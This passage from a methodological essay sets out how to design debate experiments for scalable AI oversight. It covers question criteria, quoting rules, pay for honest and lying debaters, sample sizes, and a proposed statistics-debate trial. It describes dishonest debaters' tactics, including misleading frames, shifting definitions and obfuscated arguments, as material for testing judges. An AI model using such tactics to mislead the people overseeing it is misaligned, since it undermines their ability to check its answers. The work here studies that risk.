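| Criterion | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The experimenters know the correct answer | Nobody can tell whether the judge was right |
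| Some wrong answer is plausible | The honest debater wins however bad the judge is |
| The debaters know more than the judge | The experimenters could just ask the judge |
| A full proof is too long for the debate | The honest debater writes out the proof, and the exchange hardly matters |
| The judge can check some facts | The debate is like one about a coin toss that only the debaters saw |
| The liar has no tells | Honesty wins for reasons that may not apply to AI systems |
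| There are enough questions, judges and debaters | Real differences get lost in chance variation |
| The task tests a known bias (optional) | Nobody learns whether debate corrects that bias or strengthens it |
| The task is realistic (ideally) | The result may not carry over to science, ethics or other real uses |

OpenAI's game with pictures of cats and dogs meets the first five criteria, and its supply of questions is unlimited because any photograph can be used. But judges can easily force debaters to reveal who is lying, the game has no obvious connection to any bias, and nobody needs an AI system to argue about a hidden photograph.

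### Criteria that conflict

Questions that have both a certain answer and a plausible wrong one are hard to find, because the more certain the right answer is, the harder it may be to defend any other. The NYU group used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, and its debaters still called 10% of them a toss-up.

Questions that test a bias can have proofs that are too short for a useful debate. Psychologists study biased decisions with choices such as $2 for certain or a gamble that pays $1 with 40% probability and $3 otherwise. The gamble is worth $2.20 on average. Once an honest debater writes out that calculation, the dishonest one has little left to argue.

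It can also leave the experimenters without a correct answer. Irving and Askell discuss a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent real employers about 5,000 résumés, some with White-sounding names and others with African American-sounding names. The name changed the chance of a reply even when the résumés were otherwise identical. Debaters could argue about whether to call one of these applicants, but nobody knows the right decision, only that it shouldn't depend on the name. The experimenters could test whether debate makes the name matter less, but they couldn't calculate judge accuracy.

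Realistic subjects also require experts, and few experts are practised liars, so a study that insists on both will struggle to find enough debaters.

Irving and Askell propose running many different experiments, starting with artificial tasks. They admit that this takes longer and may miss problems that appear only when several criteria apply together. The experiments so far could miss such problems too. The story experiments had plenty of questions with known answers but only a knowledge gap, while the physics debates had a real skill gap but too few questions to measure anything precisely.

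Barnes and colleagues later wrote their own list for the physics questions. Like Irving and Askell, they wanted one clear answer that the debaters knew, that attentive judges often got wrong, and that no single argument could establish. They added three requirements:

- The experimenters must understand the problem well enough to see which claims are false and how the parts of an argument fit together. This is at odds with choosing hard questions, but experimenters can study a problem for much longer than a judge can.
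- The debaters must understand why the answer is right. Having seen it happen isn't enough.
- The question must need little formal mathematics. The team was already fairly confident that debate would work there and wanted to study less exact reasoning.

Their list of requirements doesn't include a large supply of questions, the absence of tells or a known bias. That suited their aim of finding "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". One good question can expose a fault in the rules, but experimenters need dozens to measure how often judges are right.

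### Rules for the exchange

Judges should be able to ask questions, because otherwise misunderstandings like the one in OpenAI's debate about P and BPP go uncorrected. Michael and colleagues also showed debaters the judge's latest probabilities, so that an honest debater could see when an argument had failed. Questions may matter less when the topic is very clear, as in Khan and colleagues' AI debates. If experimenters are worried about unintended cues about who is lying, they can let one judge question the debaters and have other judges read the finished transcript.

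Software should verify every quote, because a GPT-4-Turbo judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments did worse when debaters couldn't quote the story. The rules of the music-review game in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) also forbid lies about where a quote appears in the text. NYU's software listed the debaters' quotes in the order they appeared in the story, which helped the judge in the debate about the Russian spy.

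If there is no text to quote, the judge needs something else to trust. Michael and colleagues suggest letting debaters run the code in debates about computer programs and link to web pages in debates about open-ended questions. But the debates about COVID-19 suggest that links are harder to judge than quotes.

Debaters also need to be able to object in their own words. In Ought's film-review study, they could rebut only with quotes, so they couldn't tell judges what was missing from the case for a false claim. A sentence such as "None of this shows that the reviewer cared about the film's politics" might have been enough to defeat one such claim.

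### Debaters and judges

Weak liars can ruin an experiment, as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did in NYU's code pilots. Experimenters should recruit people who already argue well, give them practice, and reward a successful lie at least as much as a successful defence of the truth. Parrish and colleagues paid writers five times as much for a successful lie.

At NYU, participants had separate rankings as honest and dishonest debaters. A debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer. Raising that probability from 10% to 20% added as much to the score as raising it from 40% to 80%, so a debater who was far behind still had a reason to try. Judges lost points for extra rounds, but debaters didn't, because if they had, a debater who expected to lose might have argued badly to end the debate sooner.

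Judges need practice and feedback too. Everyone at NYU saw the correct answer after each debate, and the group met to discuss the debates that had gone wrong. One piece of advice from these meetings was that judges should describe to a consultant how the answer the consultant is arguing against might be true. The consultant then has to look for evidence against that answer, which gives a dishonest consultant more chances to make a mistake. The group discussed a story only after everyone had finished with it, so that nobody learned anything about a debate they had yet to judge.

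All the participants got feedback, so nobody knows how much it helped. A future overseer often won't find out the correct answer. Experimenters could therefore give feedback during training and stop it during the final test.

### What to compare and measure

Experimenters should compare debate with both consultancy and an unaided judge, using the same questions for all three. Khan and colleagues gave their unaided judges different questions. Carro and colleagues asked every judge for an answer before the session. This requires no extra participants, and it shows which judges corrected a mistake and which abandoned a correct answer. But people who have just committed to an answer may be slower to give it up.

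If there is money for a third comparison, it should be double consultancy, in which judges read a case for each answer but no replies.

Experimenters should also ask for probabilities, to measure calibration as well as accuracy. Carro and colleagues checked what would happen if an overseer used only the verdicts given with high confidence. After debates, 61.3% of all verdicts were right. Of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right, but only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold. The overseer would still be wrong on a quarter of the questions these verdicts covered, and would have to settle the rest some other way.

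Checking calibration at each level of confidence takes a lot of data. Michael and colleagues had 413 sessions and still included the probabilities from every round in their calibration graphs, because the final probabilities alone were too sparse. A smaller study can report the judges' average score under a proper scoring rule, which uses all the verdicts at once.

No participant should judge two parts of the same case. Ought couldn't fully enforce this rule in its film-review study. With 4.2 steps per tree and 7.5 judgements per step, it would have needed about 32 different people for every tree. The NYU group needed fewer people because it only had to keep each person from judging two questions about the same story.

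The researchers should also decide how they will analyse the data before they collect any. Ought set a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but its method had changed so much that the threshold was no use. It chose its settings after seeing the data, and recommended preregistering a plan for the next experiment. Such a plan should state the main measure, the number of judgements, the reasons for excluding people, and how to treat questions that turn out to be ambiguous.

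The plan should also assign sessions to debate or consultancy at random over the same period, which the NYU group didn't do.

### Fast tests before slow ones

Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from their first pilots to their final results. A good liar trying to exploit an experiment's rules could find a loophole in the first week, before researchers spend a year measuring flawed rules.

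Fast in-house work, such as the OpenAI team's physics puzzle experiments, is better while people are still finding new tricks. Researchers don't need a baseline or a representative group of judges to learn that a liar can exploit a vague word. A controlled trial makes sense once the rules have stopped changing and researchers want to know how well those rules work.

A short run of successes is weak evidence that the rules are ready. If judges get five debates in a row right, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). After 30 in a row, it is probably below 10%, which was the OpenAI team's target. This estimate holds only for liars and questions like the ones in those 30 debates.

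If researchers run the trial first and then fix a loophole, they will have measured accuracy under rules that nobody will use, and they may have to retrain the debaters. The trial should also use new questions and new judges, because the team will have adjusted its rules to the earlier ones. If a new trick appears halfway through, the researchers should finish the trial under the original rules and fix the problem afterwards.

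Some studies, such as those of how people treat advice from an ordinary chatbot, can skip the in-house stage because they have no debate rules to fix.

### How many judgements are enough

Suppose researchers want to tell an accuracy of 74% from one of 84%, which were NYU's results for consultancy and debate. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of independent judgements needed in each condition is roughly

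n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.74 and p₂ = 0.84, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.327 ÷ 0.01, or about 256. Researchers would need about 940 to tell 79% from 84%.

The NYU study had 154 debates and 96 consultancies. Even if all of them had been independent, a study of that size would detect a true ten-point gap only about 46% of the time. A significant result would also tend to overestimate the gap, because only a large measured gap can reach significance at that size.

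Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 people, 20 in each of ten groups. But they based this on testing whether the format's effect depended on people's earlier beliefs, not on the difference in final accuracy between formats, and they assumed a medium-sized effect. Between two groups with accuracy near 50%, an effect of that size would be a gap of about 25 points. With 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, they had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a ten-point gap in final accuracy.

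Judgements of the same question usually aren't independent, because a confusing question misleads many people at once. If m people judge each question and their verdicts have a correlation of ρ, researchers have to multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five judgements per question and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. Each condition then needs about 460 judgements instead of 256, or five for each of 92 questions. This may still take less work than finding 256 questions and holding a debate on each, since reading a transcript takes much less time than producing one.

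The 0.2 is an assumption. In NYU's human debates, verdicts on the same question varied about as much as verdicts on different questions, which gives no sign of a correlation. But the debates averaged fewer than 1.5 per question, too few to measure a correlation. Five people who read the same transcript also see the same good and bad arguments, so their verdicts may be more closely correlated than verdicts on separate debates.

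Extra judges can't make up for a shortage of questions. If judgements of the same question have a correlation of 0.2, 20 questions are never worth more than 100 independent judgements (20 ÷ 0.2), however many people judge them. Using the same questions in both conditions helps, because a hard question then lowers both scores and its effect partly cancels out. If each person judges several questions, the analysis also has to allow for differences between judges.

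### A trial with a skill gap

The OpenAI team found few good physics puzzles. Simulated medical studies would be easier to supply. The experimenters write a program that invents patients, decides who gets a drug and fixes how much the drug helps, so they know the correct answer. The judge sees the same tables as the debaters but has no training in statistics. A simple table might look like this:

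| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

The question is whether the drug helps. A liar can point out that patients who took it recovered less often. But doctors gave it mostly to severe cases, and within each severity group the treated patients' recovery rate was ten points higher. This example is too easy, because one comparison settles it. A usable question would add complications, such as patients who leave the study or a severity score that doctors recorded after treatment began. The experimenters would accept the question only if two statisticians, working separately, found the right answer.

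Twelve statisticians or doctoral students in statistics play the experts, and each of them argues for both true and false answers. They first spend several weeks on in-house debates about other questions, practising misleading frames, shifting definitions and obfuscated arguments. The trial begins once they have gone 30 debates without finding a new winning trick. The judges are 92 adults who haven't studied statistics since school. They have to pass a reading test and get at least one easy question about data wrong.

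Each of the 92 questions appears once as a debate and once as a consultancy. Debates have three rounds, and in each round both debaters write at the same time, up to 150 words each. A consultant gets 300 words per round. Consultants defend the correct answer on 46 questions and a wrong one on the other 46. Software checks any figure that an expert takes or calculates from the tables, and experts can object in their own words to missing evidence.

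One judge takes part in each session and can ask questions. Four others read the transcript without seeing the first judge's probabilities. Each judge gets five debates and five consultancies, assigned at random, and never sees the same question twice. This produces 460 judgements per condition. Judges give one probability after studying the tables alone and another after the arguments, and they don't learn the correct answers until the trial is over.

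Experts earn $50 an hour, plus a bonus of $40 times the average final probability that judges give to their answer, or $80 times that probability if the answer is wrong. Judges earn $20 an hour and a bonus for each question of

$8 × [1 − (1 − p)²]

where p is the final probability they gave to the correct answer. A judge who is certain and right gets $8, one who answers 50% gets $6, and one who is certain and wrong gets nothing. On average, judges earn most by stating what they believe. If a live session takes an hour and a transcript takes 20 minutes to judge, hourly pay comes to about $22,000. Bonuses, practice debates and question writing would add to that.

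The main measure is how much more accurate judges are after debates than after consultancies. The experimenters also report the change from each judge's first answer, the average Brier score, and separate results for truthful and lying consultants.

Before looking at the main result, the experimenters check how often dishonest consultants fool judges. If this happens in fewer than 30% of sessions, the consultants are too weak or the questions too easy, and the trial isn't a fair test of debate. Otherwise, the result counts against debate if the whole 95% interval for its lead is below ten points, which is roughly the lead it had with human judges in the story experiments. With this sample, the interval extends about seven points either way, so a measured lead of less than three points would count against debate.

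Even if debate passes, the twelve experts may have missed the best lie. The experimenters therefore offer $5,000 to anyone who can teach the other experts a way of lying that wins at least 20 of 30 new debates against honest debaters who know the trick and have had time to prepare an answer. If judges were only guessing, a liar would win that many about one time in twenty. A way of lying that wins this often would count against the protocol even if debate had beaten consultancy by ten points.
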